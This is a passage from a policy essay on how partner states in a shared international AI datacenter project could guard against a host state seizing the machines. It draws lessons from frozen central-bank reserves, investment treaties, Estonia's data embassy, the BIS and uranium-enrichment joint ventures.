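In the invented example, suppose partner A's embargo would cost the host 10 a month for a year, or 120 in total, and A has raised the chance of an embargo to 60 percent. The host's total expected cost is 102, and it holds back. If the host thinks only the first four months matter, it counts the embargo's cost as 40, the total expected cost drops to 54, and it seizes the datacenters. Making the embargo certain would raise that total only to 70, still not enough to deter the host.

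MacAskill, of Forethought, replies to this, although he is discussing how to bring the United States into the project. He argues that if leaders believe AI is about to improve explosively, the United States will accept much worse consequences to be in control, but other countries will also see that they could lose all their power. They would then do things that seem unthinkable today, which makes their threats more plausible.

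This is right about how angry the partners would be, but it assumes they see the danger as clearly as the host does. The host may know more, especially if the most capable model runs mainly within its borders or belongs to one of its companies. It could then act while its partners still regarded AI as an ordinary industry and were arguing about whether an embargo was worth the lost sales. A lithography embargo would also take just as long to work, however determined the partners were.

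A better reply is that the host can't be sure of its lead. It might fail to decrypt the model, its engineers might refuse to work, or the expected breakthrough might not come. With only an even chance of success, the expected gain in the example falls from 100 to 50, just below the 54 the host would lose by seizing the datacenters. If the seizure failed, the host would also face the later months of the embargo, which it had decided to ignore. Partners therefore have a reason to put at least as much effort into making a seizure likely to fail as into threatening to punish one.

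Partner states also have some quick responses. They can cut the host's access to the compute on their soil within minutes, and a training run that spans several countries would slow down at once. They can recall their engineers and freeze the host's money. Forethought mentions faster and harsher responses, namely cyberattacks, strikes on datacenters and even war. A government in a hurry would probably take these threats more seriously than an embargo if it believed them, but it is hard to believe that Canada or the Netherlands would bomb a datacenter in Texas.

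## Frozen and withheld reserves: when several custodians act together

Central banks have long kept part of their countries' reserves abroad, and many divide them among several countries so that no single government can cut them off. Their experience is the closest thing to a long record of whether spreading an asset among custodians protects its owner. Russia spent years moving its reserves out of American reach, but in 2022 it lost the use of about half of them within days because most of the other custodians were American allies and joined the United States in freezing them.

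### How a freeze works

A central bank's reserves are foreign assets that it can sell to pay for imports, repay debts or support its currency. Some are gold bars, often in another central bank's vault, and some are deposits in foreign banks. Most of the rest are government bonds, which exist only as electronic records at a securities depository, a firm that records who owns them and passes on the payments. Euroclear, a depository in Brussels, looks after more than €45 trillion of securities.

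To sell a bond, the central bank sends the depository an instruction, and the depository changes the entry and forwards the money. A government freezes the bond by forbidding the depository to carry out such instructions. Officials don't have to enter a building or learn to operate anything. The central bank still owns the bond, whereas confiscation would transfer ownership to someone else.

A long freeze does change what the owner has. When a bond that Russia holds at Euroclear pays interest or falls due, the issuer pays Euroclear. Sanctions bar Euroclear from sending the money to Russia, so the cash builds up at Euroclear. At the end of June 2026, sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the law behind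 the present freeze, this cash does not belong to the Russian central bank. Russia instead has a claim against Euroclear that it can't collect.

Euroclear invests the cash and earned €6.9 billion from the frozen assets in 2024 and €5 billion in 2025, according to *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026), a Russian state media report on Euroclear's accounts. The EU takes most of the profit for Ukraine and had received about €8 billion by the autumn of 2026. The EU's view is that the cash isn't Russia's, so the interest isn't either. Russia has kept its title to the principal but lost years of income, which most owners would consider a partial confiscation.

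### Russia's move away from the dollar

In the spring of 2018, after new American sanctions, Russia's central bank began moving its reserves out of dollars in earnest. Within three months it cut the dollar's share from about 44 percent to 22 percent. By 2021 the share was around 16 percent, and only 6.6 percent of the reserves were in the United States, according to the data company Statista. Japan held 10 percent, France, Germany and Austria together held about 25 percent, and Russia kept its gold at home. *What and where are Russia's $300 billion in reserves*, a Reuters factbox in the Fiji Times, lists $207 billion in euros and $67 billion in dollars at the start of 2022.

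This would have worked fairly well against the United States alone. An American freeze would have reached between 6.6 and 16 percent of the reserves, depending on whether banks in other countries also withheld Russia's dollars, as Bankers Trust had tried to do with Libya's.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later the EU, the United States, Britain and Canada announced that they would jointly restrict Russia's use of its central bank reserves, and Japan and Switzerland soon followed. Exante Data's *Historical Freeze of Russia's Central Bank Reserves* estimated that the measures blocked about half the reserves in one weekend. In March the Russian finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said that Russia couldn't use about $300 billion of its $640 billion, according to Interfax (2022). That is 47 percent, about three times the largest share the United States could have blocked alone.

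In *The Euroclear Saga*, a paper for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, Jan Balliauw (2026) finds it a mystery that Russia didn't bring most of the money home before it invaded. He concludes that Moscow expected a short war and a lukewarm Western response.

Al Jazeera's *Which countries, besides Russia, have assets frozen by the EU?* (2025) lists the frozen sums by country, which total about €290 billion.

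| Country | Frozen Russian assets (billion euros) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 180 | 62% |
| Japan | 28 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 27 | 9% |
| France | 19 | 7% |
| Canada | 15.1 | 5% |
| Luxembourg | 10 | 3% |
| Switzerland | 6.2 | 2% |
| United States | 4.3 | 1% |

The figure for Luxembourg is doubtful. The Moscow Times (2025), citing the Financial Times, puts it at about €10,000. It also gives Germany only €200 million, which is hard to reconcile with the quarter of all reserves that Russia supposedly had in France, Germany and Austria. The older figures probably classify reserves by who issued the bonds, while the table classifies them by who keeps the records. Russia had lent to many governments, but most of the records of those loans were at one depository in Brussels. Datacenters in many countries have the same weakness if a single American company operates them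 all.

### Custodians that move together

Suppose a central bank divides its reserves equally among three countries, each of which has a 10 percent chance of freezing its part. The expected loss is 10 percent of the reserves, the same as if one of those countries held everything. Spreading the reserves only changes the chance of losing everything at once. If the three governments decide independently, that chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If they always act together, it is 10 percent, the same as with one country. If 8 of each country's 10 percentage points come from an event that would lead all three to freeze the reserves, such as a war, it is still about 8 percent.

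After Russia invaded Ukraine, several of the countries holding its reserves froze them together. Russia kept the gold in its own vaults, and it kept its yuan because China didn't join the freeze. A country that fears sanctions might therefore do better to divide its money between rival blocs, though it would then risk losing part of it in a dispute with either one.

The plans for allied datacenters exclude non-allied countries, at least at first. The nine founding members in MacAskill's plan can trust each other more than they could trust China, but they are likely to see emergencies the same way.

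The danger of joint action depends on whom the hosts would act against. If the United States alone seized the datacenters on its soil, the other hosts would be its victims and would have no reason to help. Joint action is a greater danger to an owner that several hosts distrust. That could be an AI company with sites across the alliance, as in Bostrom's proposal, or a country that bought a stake later, as China might under MacAskill's plan. It could also be a founding country that fell out with the United States, if the other hosts decided they needed the United States more.

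### Why Belgium resisted using the money

Freezing the reserves took a weekend. Nearly five years later, the EU still has not used the principal, largely because of Belgium.

American financial support for Ukraine ended in 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a "reparations loan". The EU would borrow the cash at Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would formally keep its claim on Euroclear, so the Commission denied that this was confiscation. EU leaders discussed lending up to €140 billion, and Britain and Canada backed the plan, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

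Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, thought his country would end up paying. If the sanctions ended before Russia paid reparations, Euroclear would owe Moscow money that it had already lent out. Balliauw, who clearly sympathizes with the Belgian side and had good access to it, writes that the government feared a claim of several hundred billion euros, which would be enough to bankrupt the state. An investment treaty that Belgium and Luxembourg signed with the Soviet Union in 1989 would let Russia take such a claim to arbitration. De Wever called the treaty a "Sword of Damocles", according to IISD's *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets*. Belgian officials also expected Russia to seize about €17 billion that Euroclear's clients still had in Russia, and worried that other central banks would move their reserves out of the euro.

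De Wever asked every member state for an unlimited guarantee. In October 2025 he compared the frozen Russian assets in Belgium to a goose that laid golden eggs, and said that if Europe used them, the other countries holding such assets should use theirs too.

At the summit on 18 December, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, was ready to outvote Belgium. But De Wever had telephoned his colleagues a week earlier and believed he had enough support to block a vote. The Commission accepted most of the Belgian amendments, and then around 10 p.m. the leaders received a text that offered Belgium "a full and uncapped guarantee", with the word "uncapped" still in brackets. Giorgia Meloni of Italy said her parliament would never approve it. Emmanuel Macron, whose country's banks held about €18 billion of Russian money, then joined the opponents.

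The leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets against the EU budget, with Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic exempt from the cost. A text supported by 25 of them and published by the European Council (2025) reserves the right to use the Russian assets to repay the loan. Hungary then held up the loan until April 2026.

Belgium could not have stopped the asset plan alone, although a Reuters report carried by IENE, *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025), attributes the plan's failure "above all" to Belgium. Belgium prevailed by asking the other states to share the risk, and several of them liked the plan much less once it might cost them money. A host state that would have to pay for a seized datacenter from its own budget would have a similar reason to hesitate, and so would any allies it asked for a guarantee.

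Belgium's reluctance helped Russia because the other governments needed Belgian cooperation to get at the money. A host country that wants to seize a datacenter on its own territory doesn't need other countries' cooperation. The Belgian example is therefore encouraging mainly when a coalition wants to use machines in a reluctant member's territory.

### How the EU removed a veto

Under the original sanctions law, the freeze lapsed every six months unless all 27 member states renewed it, so any one of them could have released the money. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the EU worried during the loan talks that one of them would.

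On 12 December 2025, six days before the summit, the Council of the EU adopted the new regulation by majority vote, using a treaty clause for economic emergencies that does not require unanimity. The ban on transfers now has no expiry date and ends only when Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine enough for reconstruction and no longer seriously threatens the EU's economy. The Commission must review the measure by 31 December 2026 and once a year after that.

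Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), a legal commentary, argues that this violates the EU treaties because the freeze is still foreign policy and so still needs unanimity. The Russian central bank has challenged the freeze in the EU's courts (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the bank 18.17 trillion rubles, or about €200 billion, as Meduza (2026) reported. The EU regulation forbids enforcement of such rulings, and Euroclear has gone to court in Belgium to block this one.

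The unanimity requirement gave Russia some hope of getting its money back, but the other governments set the requirement aside once they thought one government might use its veto. Partner states should expect similar pressure on voting rules such as MacAskill's two-thirds requirement. In an emergency, a majority that controlled the machines might well find another clause that allowed it to act.

The argument over the principal has continued. In August 2026 Poland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden asked the Commission to look for new ways to use the assets, and Belgium replied that its position had not changed (The Star, *Belgium rejects renewed push on frozen Russian assets*, 2026). In September the Commission was considering a new entity to hold about €200 billion of the assets in Euroclear's place (The Insider, *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion*, 2026, citing the Financial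 Times). That would bypass the reluctant custodian. By November the idea had lost momentum again. The EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that adding the assets to the talks on the next EU budget "would make the discussion impossible", and the Commission proposed another loan, of €45 billion (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026).

A coalition could not get around a reluctant datacenter host so easily, because it would have to move thousands of racks of equipment out through the host's ports and airports.

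### Venezuela's gold in London

The Venezuelan dispute was about who could act for the owner of the gold. The Bank of England holds 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. In February 2019 Britain recognized the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro, who actually governed the country. Each man appointed a board for the central bank, and both boards sent the Bank of England instructions about the gold.

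The UK Supreme Court ruled in December 2021 that British judges had to accept whomever their government recognized as Venezuela's president. In July 2022 the High Court ruled for Guaidó's board. He never received the gold, and the opposition dissolved his interim government at the end of that year. The United States captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. In July she wrote to King Charles to ask for the gold after earthquakes killed thousands of people (Lopez, 2026, *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London*). In September Venezuela was reportedly close to a deal to move it to New York (The Jerusalem Post, *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*). At the end of October Rodríguez was still demanding its return.

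Britain has therefore withheld Venezuela's gold for more than seven years without confiscating it, by refusing instructions from the people in power there. A host state could do the same to a partner after a disputed election or a coup. It could say, perhaps sincerely, that it no longer knew who was entitled to use that partner's share of the machines.

### Afghanistan's reserves in New York

When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The United States blocked the money at once. Custodians in Europe and the Gulf withheld roughly $2 billion more, so here too, spreading the reserves across countries did not keep them available to whoever controlled the central bank.

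In February 2022 President Biden formalized the freeze under IEEPA, the emergency powers law. He set aside half of the $7 billion for the benefit of the Afghan people. The other half stayed in New York while relatives of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 pursued it in court. Biden's order only kept the money available for their claims, although Fortune (2022) wrote that the administration was already using frozen assets to compensate the families.

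In September 2022 the United States moved the first $3.5 billion to a new foundation in Switzerland, which keeps it at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. In February 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that the families could not have the other half. He held that the Afghan central bank was immune, and that awarding its money to pay the Taliban's debts would amount to recognizing the Taliban as Afghanistan's government. More than five years after the freeze began, the Taliban have apparently received none of the money.

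The American government formally took none of the reserves for itself, but it moved half of them to another country, under trustees that the people running the central bank had not chosen. A host country could similarly "set aside" a partner's chips for some worthy purpose and say it had not confiscated them.

### Belgium's gold in France

Belgium had been the depositor in such a case during the Second World War. Before Germany invaded in May 1940, the National Bank of Belgium sent its gold abroad and entrusted about 198 tonnes to the Bank of France, worth about $223 million at the official price then. France was an obvious choice because it was a neighbor with a large army and strong reasons to oppose Germany.

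In June the French navy shipped the gold to Dakar, in French West Africa. Within days France had a new government and an armistice. Germany then demanded the gold, nominally to return it to the central bank in occupied Brussels, and the Vichy government agreed in the autumn of 1940. The crates were moved across the Sahara and on to Berlin by rail, river, truck, camel and plane, which took until May 1942. Germany requisitioned the gold and spent much of it through Switzerland.

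Germany had already used a similar method in 1939. After occupying Prague, it obtained gold that Czechoslovakia's central bank had placed with the Bank for International Settlements. The central bank's directors had signed the transfer instructions under pressure.

Belgium got its gold back after about four years. Its central bank sued the Bank of France in New York, where the French had gold of their own, and the Bank of France replaced the full amount in October 1944, after the liberation of Paris. Belgium recovered its loss because its custodian still had gold outside German reach and a friendly government had returned to power in France.

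Spreading reserves across countries worked much better for Belgium than for Russia. The gold that Belgium had sent to Britain and the United States stayed safe because defeating France gave Germany no control over London or New York. The partners in a datacenter plan can expect the same benefit if a coup, an invasion or an extreme election result affects only one host, but not if a single crisis leads all the hosts to respond the same way.

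### Claims in a ledger and machines in a building

A government can shut down a datacenter almost as easily as it can freeze reserves, but using a seized datacenter is much harder than spending seized reserves. Frozen cash is immediately useful to whoever gets the right to spend it, so the obstacles in the Russian case were all legal and political. To use the datacenter, a government would also need passwords, staff and a readable model, which no court ruling or vote would provide.

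Datacenters are also much more sensitive to delay than reserves. Venezuela's gold is now worth about $4 billion, twice its value when the High Court ruled in 2022 (Martinez 2026, *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*). If Britain released it tomorrow, Venezuela would still have the wealth, though it would have lost the use of it in the meantime. But if a host shut a partner out of its datacenter for as long as Russia has been without its reserves, and the world's compute kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the partner's chips would fall to little more than 1 percent of their original share of the world total. Even a temporary freeze would therefore do most of the damage of a confiscation. Resistance like Belgium's, which slowed only the step from freezing the reserves to using the money, would come too late.

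Countries that host datacenters might fear for their reputations as Belgium does, since seizing one datacenter would make it harder to attract the next. The evidence is mixed. Euroclear's chief executive told Balliauw in March 2024 that it held more than €38 trillion in securities, and by mid-2026 the figure was above €45 trillion. Rising prices account for some of that increase, and the EU has so far only frozen the Russian assets. Still, investors don't seem to have left Euroclear in large numbers after it shut out one of its largest clients, perhaps because few alternatives are as convenient. Companies in a hurry to build datacenters may likewise overlook a host's past seizure.

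These cases are also a biased sample, since they are well known because somebody blocked or took the assets. The world's central banks hold more than $12 trillion in foreign currency reserves, and nearly all of it remains available to its owners each year. The cases show how a freeze unfolds but give little idea of how likely one is. If a government ever considered a freeze and dropped the idea because the owner had spread its money too widely, it probably left no public record.

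## Legal safeguards: treaties, immunities and compensation

Governments that share datacenters can agree in advance that no host may seize them. In an investment treaty, the host promises to compensate foreign owners if it seizes their property. An immunity agreement bars the host's officials from entering a building or touching its contents. A treaty can also create a joint enterprise that owns the facilities and gives each member a say in where they are located. The table compares four existing arrangements.

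| Arrangement | What the host promises | Who enforces it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment treaty | To pay for what it expropriates and to treat foreign investors fairly | Arbitrators chosen for the case, then courts wherever the host has assets | Three to nine years in the cases below |
| Estonia's datacenter in Luxembourg | To keep its officials out | Arbitrators chosen for the case | Two or three months just to appoint them |
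| Bank for International Settlements | Not to seize or restrict the bank's property, even in war | A standing tribunal | No wait for a tribunal to form |
| Treaty of Almelo (uranium enrichment) | To share ownership and control equally | The member governments, or arbitrators if no member objects on security grounds | Two or three months just to appoint them |

### What an investment treaty pays for

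An investment treaty lets a foreign company take the host government to international arbitration instead of relying on the host's own courts. At least 2,608 investment agreements are in force, according to *AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Most of them require a government to pay for property it expropriates and to give investors "fair and equitable treatment", which protects them against arbitrary conduct that falls short of expropriation.

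A government can expropriate a company without taking legal title to it. The test is whether the owner has suffered a "substantial deprivation" of its rights, for instance when officials replace the managers or run the business day to day. The Dutch minister's order over the chipmaker Nexperia may not have met this test, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, a legal commentary. The minister had gained the power to block the company's decisions but had not yet blocked one.

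A host country would clearly meet the test if it threw out a datacenter's operator and ran the machines itself. It might not if it secretly copied the model weights, because the owner would still have its building, chips and model. The owner could claim unfair treatment instead, but it would first have to discover the copying, and arbitrators would struggle to put a price on it.

Many newer treaties make an exception for essential security. Some let arbitrators review whether the government used the exception in good faith, while others leave that judgment to the government. The Dutch treaty with China has no such exception, so the Netherlands would have to plead necessity, a general defense in international law. It would need to show that it faced a grave and imminent peril and had no milder way to deal with it. A government that seized a frontier AI model would almost certainly plead national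 security too, and its claim would be more plausible than a Dutch claim about cheap car chips.

Arbitration is slow. Bear Creek, a Canadian company that lost a silver project in Peru, brought its case in 2014 and won in 2017. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, brought a case in 2012 over Germany's early closure of nuclear plants and settled in 2021. The German utility E.ON waited from 2015 to January 2024 for an award against Spain over cuts to renewable energy payments, and annulment proceedings followed. Huawei's case over Sweden's decision to keep its equipment out of 5G networks began in January 2022 and was still pending in 2026.

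Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, has reportedly begun the process under the Chinese treaty, which starts with a six-month cooling-off period. It claims more than $8 billion in damages, though Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that lawyers doubt it would get the full sum. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) reports that the minister had suspended his order but not revoked it. In November 2026, more than a year after the intervention, an Amsterdam court put new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

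Even an owner that wins its case usually gets money instead of the asset. One reason is that other countries' courts can collect a debt much more easily than they can make a foreign government leave a building. Many cases go to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center. Under its convention, courts in every member country must enforce the monetary part of an award as if it were a final judgment of their own, but they have no such duty to enforce an order to return a datacenter.

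Governments usually pay arbitration awards against them. ICSID studied its monetary awards through 2021 and found that about 90 percent of damages awards with a known outcome ended in voluntary payment or a settlement. But Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in one year, leaving at least $1.3 billion outstanding. Creditors can generally seize only a government's commercial property, not property that serves official functions. Franz Sedelmayer, a German investor, pursued Russian assets for a decade and recovered only part of his award.

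Compensation also lets a determined government buy what it wants. Germany paid Vattenfall €1.4 billion, a third of the €4.3 billion the company had claimed. At Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figure of roughly $10 billion for a 100-megawatt site, a one-gigawatt campus would be worth about $100 billion over its life. A government that expected to control the first AGI would probably consider even the full price cheap, and a later government might have to pay it.

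Partner states most need treaty protection against the United States, but of the eight other founders in MacAskill's plan, only South Korea appears to have an agreement that lets its investors take the United States to arbitration over an expropriation. Even then, arbitrators must accept the agreement's security exception once a government invokes it. An investor from another country can sometimes get protection by owning a site through a company in a state with a better treaty, but Quinn Emanuel warns that this may fail if the investor restructures after a dispute is foreseeable. A partner state that had only been promised a share of computing time would probably have a weaker claim than a company that owned the chips.

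### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia wanted to keep its data out of a host country's reach rather than be compensated for losing it. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it keeps backups of ten important sets of state data in a datacenter there, including its land, business and population registers, according to e-Estonia (2020). People often call the site a data embassy, though it is not legally one. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains that Estonia asked for a separate agreement because it did not want to be the first country to test in court whether the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects servers.

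Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia makes the premises "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". The text appears in the bill to approve it, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017). No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval. Estonia's equipment is immune "from every form of legal process", and its data counts as state archives. Luxembourg may not restrict the site's communications, and Estonia may encrypt them.

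These terms forbid most of the steps in a seizure, but a host acting in bad faith could still get around them. The agreement presumes Estonia's approval to enter "in case of fire or other emergencies" that need immediate protective measures, so the host could enter by claiming an emergency. It also gives people no immunity, so technicians could be arrested or threatened.

Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end their agreement with 24 months' notice, which is long enough for Estonia to remove its machines. Luxembourg may then hand the equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If it can't identify one, it must protect the equipment as it protects its own archives until a legal representative appears. After a coup in a partner country, a similar rule in an AI treaty would prohibit the host from using that partner's chips while it was unclear who governed the partner, though it would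 not settle that question.

Monaco opened its own data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Luxembourg has had little reason to seize either Monaco's site or Estonia's. A copy of Estonia's land register, for example, would be of little use to it, whereas a count­ry hosting a frontier model could gain a great deal by taking it.

### Britain and the Czech gold

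The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is based in Basel, Switzerland, and serves central banks, has an even stronger promise on paper. Its charter (BIS, 1930) makes its property and the deposits it holds "immune in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure and similar measures. Switzerland agreed not to change the charter without the consent of six other governments. A standing tribunal hears disputes, which avoids the months it can take to appoint arbitrators.

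The immunity also bound Britain, which complied in peacetime even though this helped Germany. On 21 March 1939, days after Germany occupied Prague, the BIS asked the Bank of England to move about £5.6 million in gold from one of its accounts to another. According to the Bank of England's history of its war years, British officials were fairly sure that the first account was Czech and believed that the second was German, but they moved the gold the same day.

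In June the chancellor, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that Britain's treaty obligations prevented the government from stopping such transfers "by way of legislation or otherwise" (Hansard, 1939). Harold Macmillan, a future prime minister, asked whether Britain could take the matter to the tribunal. Simon replied that, as far as he knew, there was no legal dispute for it to decide.

The government took a different view once Britain was at war, and the Treasury planned not to observe the full immunity. On 4 September, the day after Britain declared war, the Bank of England's governor, Montagu Norman, warned the Treasury in a letter that this contradicted the usual reading of the immunity and would surprise neutral states. The Treasury went ahead, telling the Bank to consult it before acting on any BIS order and saying it would not authorize orders likely to benefit the enemy.

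Britain respected the immunity when breaking it might have helped the gold's rightful owner, but overrode it within days when its own security was at stake. A government hosting an AI project might make the same choice if it believed a rival was about to build AGI.

The immunity also protects the BIS from governments, but the BIS can still cut off a member. In March 2022 it suspended Russia's central bank from all its services (Reuters, *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services*, 2022). An AI organization with the same status could shut out one of its members, and the organization's immunity might prevent national courts from helping that member.

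### Eurodif and Urenco

Governments have twice built joint enterprises, Eurodif and Urenco, to enrich uranium into fuel for nuclear power plants. Like frontier AI, enrichment requires expensive facilities and has military uses, since the same process can make material for bombs. Eurodif put its plant in one country, while Urenco put plants in three.

| | Eurodif | Urenco |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | France 28%, Italy 25%, Belgium 11%, Spain 11%, and 25% through Sofidif, which was 60% French and 40% Iranian | Equal shares for Britain, Germany and the Netherlands |
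| Siting | France | All three countries, with joint approval of major sites |
| Control | A company under French law, with the technology in French hands | A joint committee of the three governments, which decides unanimously |
| Leaving | Iran canceled in 1979 and settled its claims in 1991 | One year's notice after the first ten years |

According to an old report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, France held about 43 percent of Eurodif's shares, counting its part of Sofidif, and Iran held 10 percent. France lacked a majority, but it had the plant and the technology, and only its laws applied.

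In 1974 the shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, in return for the right to buy a tenth of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, it was Iran's new government, not France, that canceled the agreement after the 1979 revolution, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power.

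Iran demanded its loan back, while French companies wanted compensation for the canceled orders. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021), a report of a 1982 ruling, records that the companies asked French courts to attach the loan repayments due to Iran. A later agreement to send the dispute to international arbitration included a partial repayment of $330 million, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*. The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest.

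By then Iran wanted the fuel, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its indirect shareholding, but the 1991 settlement gave it no right to uranium or technology, according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007). In 2007 France also blocked Iran's dividends under United Nations sanctions. In a document circulated by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, Iran complained that France had also kept 50 tonnes of its natural uranium despite a court decision in Lausanne.

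Iran eventually received money through its Eurodif shares and contracts, but never any enriched uranium. The other partners did receive enriched uranium, so a plant in one country can serve foreign shareholders for years while relations are good. The case illustrates what happens when a partner's government changes and the host alone can decide whether to resume deliveries. It is a poor example of seizure because of Iran's own cancellation.

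Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco, a uranium-enrichment joint venture, under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. Each agreed to build its own pilot plant, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group. The treaty (*Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971) gives each country the right to an equal stake. Any of them can veto a major new site, an export of equipment or a transfer of technology to another country. None may enrich uranium commercially outside Urenco with centrifuges, the spinning machines it uses.

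Urenco later built a plant in New Mexico, but only after its three governments had signed a separate agreement with the United States in 1992, according to a later treaty published by the UK Government. They set the terms with the new host before construction, when refusing a site is much easier than after the plant is running.

If one of Urenco's original hosts seized its plant, the other two would still have plants and the knowledge to run them. The host would gain little new technology. That is an advantage over Eurodif, but no member has tested it by seizing a plant. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have also been close allies throughout, and might have cooperated just as well under a weaker treaty.

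Sharing the technology also exposed it to theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. He needed years and a factory to use the designs, whereas someone who stole readable model weights would need only enough chips.

### Clauses for a shared AI project

An AI treaty could borrow most of the Estonian terms. If the project owned the chips and the treaty treated the model weights as the project's archives, copying the weights would be a clear breach even if the machines kept running. The treaty would also need to protect the staff and oblige the host to keep supplying power and network connections, because a host can shut down a datacenter without entering it.

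Urenco's unanimity rule would protect the partners better than shares in a company, but the United States would probably not accept it. MacAskill's proposal gives the United States enough votes to settle most questions alone, and his examples of decisions that need a larger majority do not include where to build datacenters. Unless the treaty fixed each country's share of the datacenters, the United States might be able to build most of the later ones at home.

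The Eurodif case is a reason to add another clause, under which a member's right to use the machines would not expire while the host is shutting it out. Otherwise the host could wait for the contract to end. The draft treaty published by Forethought is an interim arrangement, which members would have to replace within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. They could therefore be renegotiating just when the host had the most to gain from leaving the agreement.

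Disputes would also need a faster procedure. Under both the Estonian agreement and the Treaty of Almelo, each side has two months to name an arbitrator. If a seat stays empty, a government can ask an outside judge to fill it after three months under the Estonian agreement, or after two months under the Treaty of Almelo (three for the chairman). A host could copy the weights and finish a 100-day training run before the arbitrators had reviewed the case. A standing tribunal like the one for the BIS could start at once. The partners should not copy Almelo's rule that any member can block arbitration on security grounds, since a host that had seized a datacenter would use it.

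The host would still need some emergency powers so that it could respond to a fire or to hackers stealing the model without waiting for nine governments to agree. A narrow treaty clause could let the host enter the building, cut the power and disconnect the network for, say, 72 hours, with the partners' inspectors present. It would not let the host run the machines for itself, copy data or remove chips. Without such a clause, the host could plead necessity, but that defense excuses a breach only while the danger lasts, and the host might still owe compensation.

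Domestic courts might not enforce these limits. American courts follow a later act of Congress even if it conflicts with a treaty, and British courts do the same with an Act of Parliament. The Dutch constitution puts many treaty provisions above ordinary statutes, so a partner would probably have a better chance in a Dutch court. A project choosing between sites could take this into account.

### When the host breaks the treaty

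If a host ignores the treaty altogether, its partners can suspend their own obligations, go to the tribunal and claim compensation. None of this restores their control of the machines or erases a copied model. By the time the tribunal ruled, the host might have a better model and no longer need the one it took.

A treaty may be useful even if nobody can force the host to obey it. A clear ban on entering the datacenter makes it harder for a government to present a seizure as routine regulation, and it gives officials and engineers a reason to refuse to help. Concern for neutral opinion had some effect on Britain in 1939. The government set aside the BIS's immunity but promised to let orders through when it was satisfied that they were for neutral countries.

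A treaty can also require other countries to act. EU courts have become hostile to investment claims between EU members, but courts in Australia, Britain and the United States have allowed investors to enforce awards against Spain. In 2024 the English Court of Appeal upheld one award of €101 million. Judges in these three countries could act against a friendly government because they had an award and a convention to apply, and did not have to decide for themselves whether Spain had behaved badly.

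If a host country seized a datacenter, each partner in the AI project would prefer to leave retaliation to the others. Their treaty could solve this by requiring every member to stop delivering chips and chipmaking equipment to the host as soon as a tribunal found a breach. A supplier such as South Korea would then be meeting an obligation rather than choosing to punish an ally. The cutoff would badly hurt a small host. It would work against the United States only if South Korea and the Netherlands kept to the treaty after the United States had broken it.

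## Physical safeguards: siting, guards and dependence on spare parts

A host government that breaks a treaty still has to hold the datacenter and keep it working. Partners can try to make this harder by dividing the chips among many sites, posting their own guards and technicians, installing generators, and making the host depend on spare parts from abroad. In 1975 the United States had thousands of its own people at about two dozen sites in Turkey and controlled most of the Turkish military's spare parts. Turkey still took command of the sites within a day or two and kept the most valuable ones shut for three years.

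### Turkey and the American bases

The dispute began in July 1974, when Greece's military government organized a coup in Cyprus and Turkey invaded. By mid-August Turkish troops held about 40 percent of the island. American law allowed Turkey to use American weapons only in self-defense, so Congress banned military sales and aid to Turkey from 5 February 1975.

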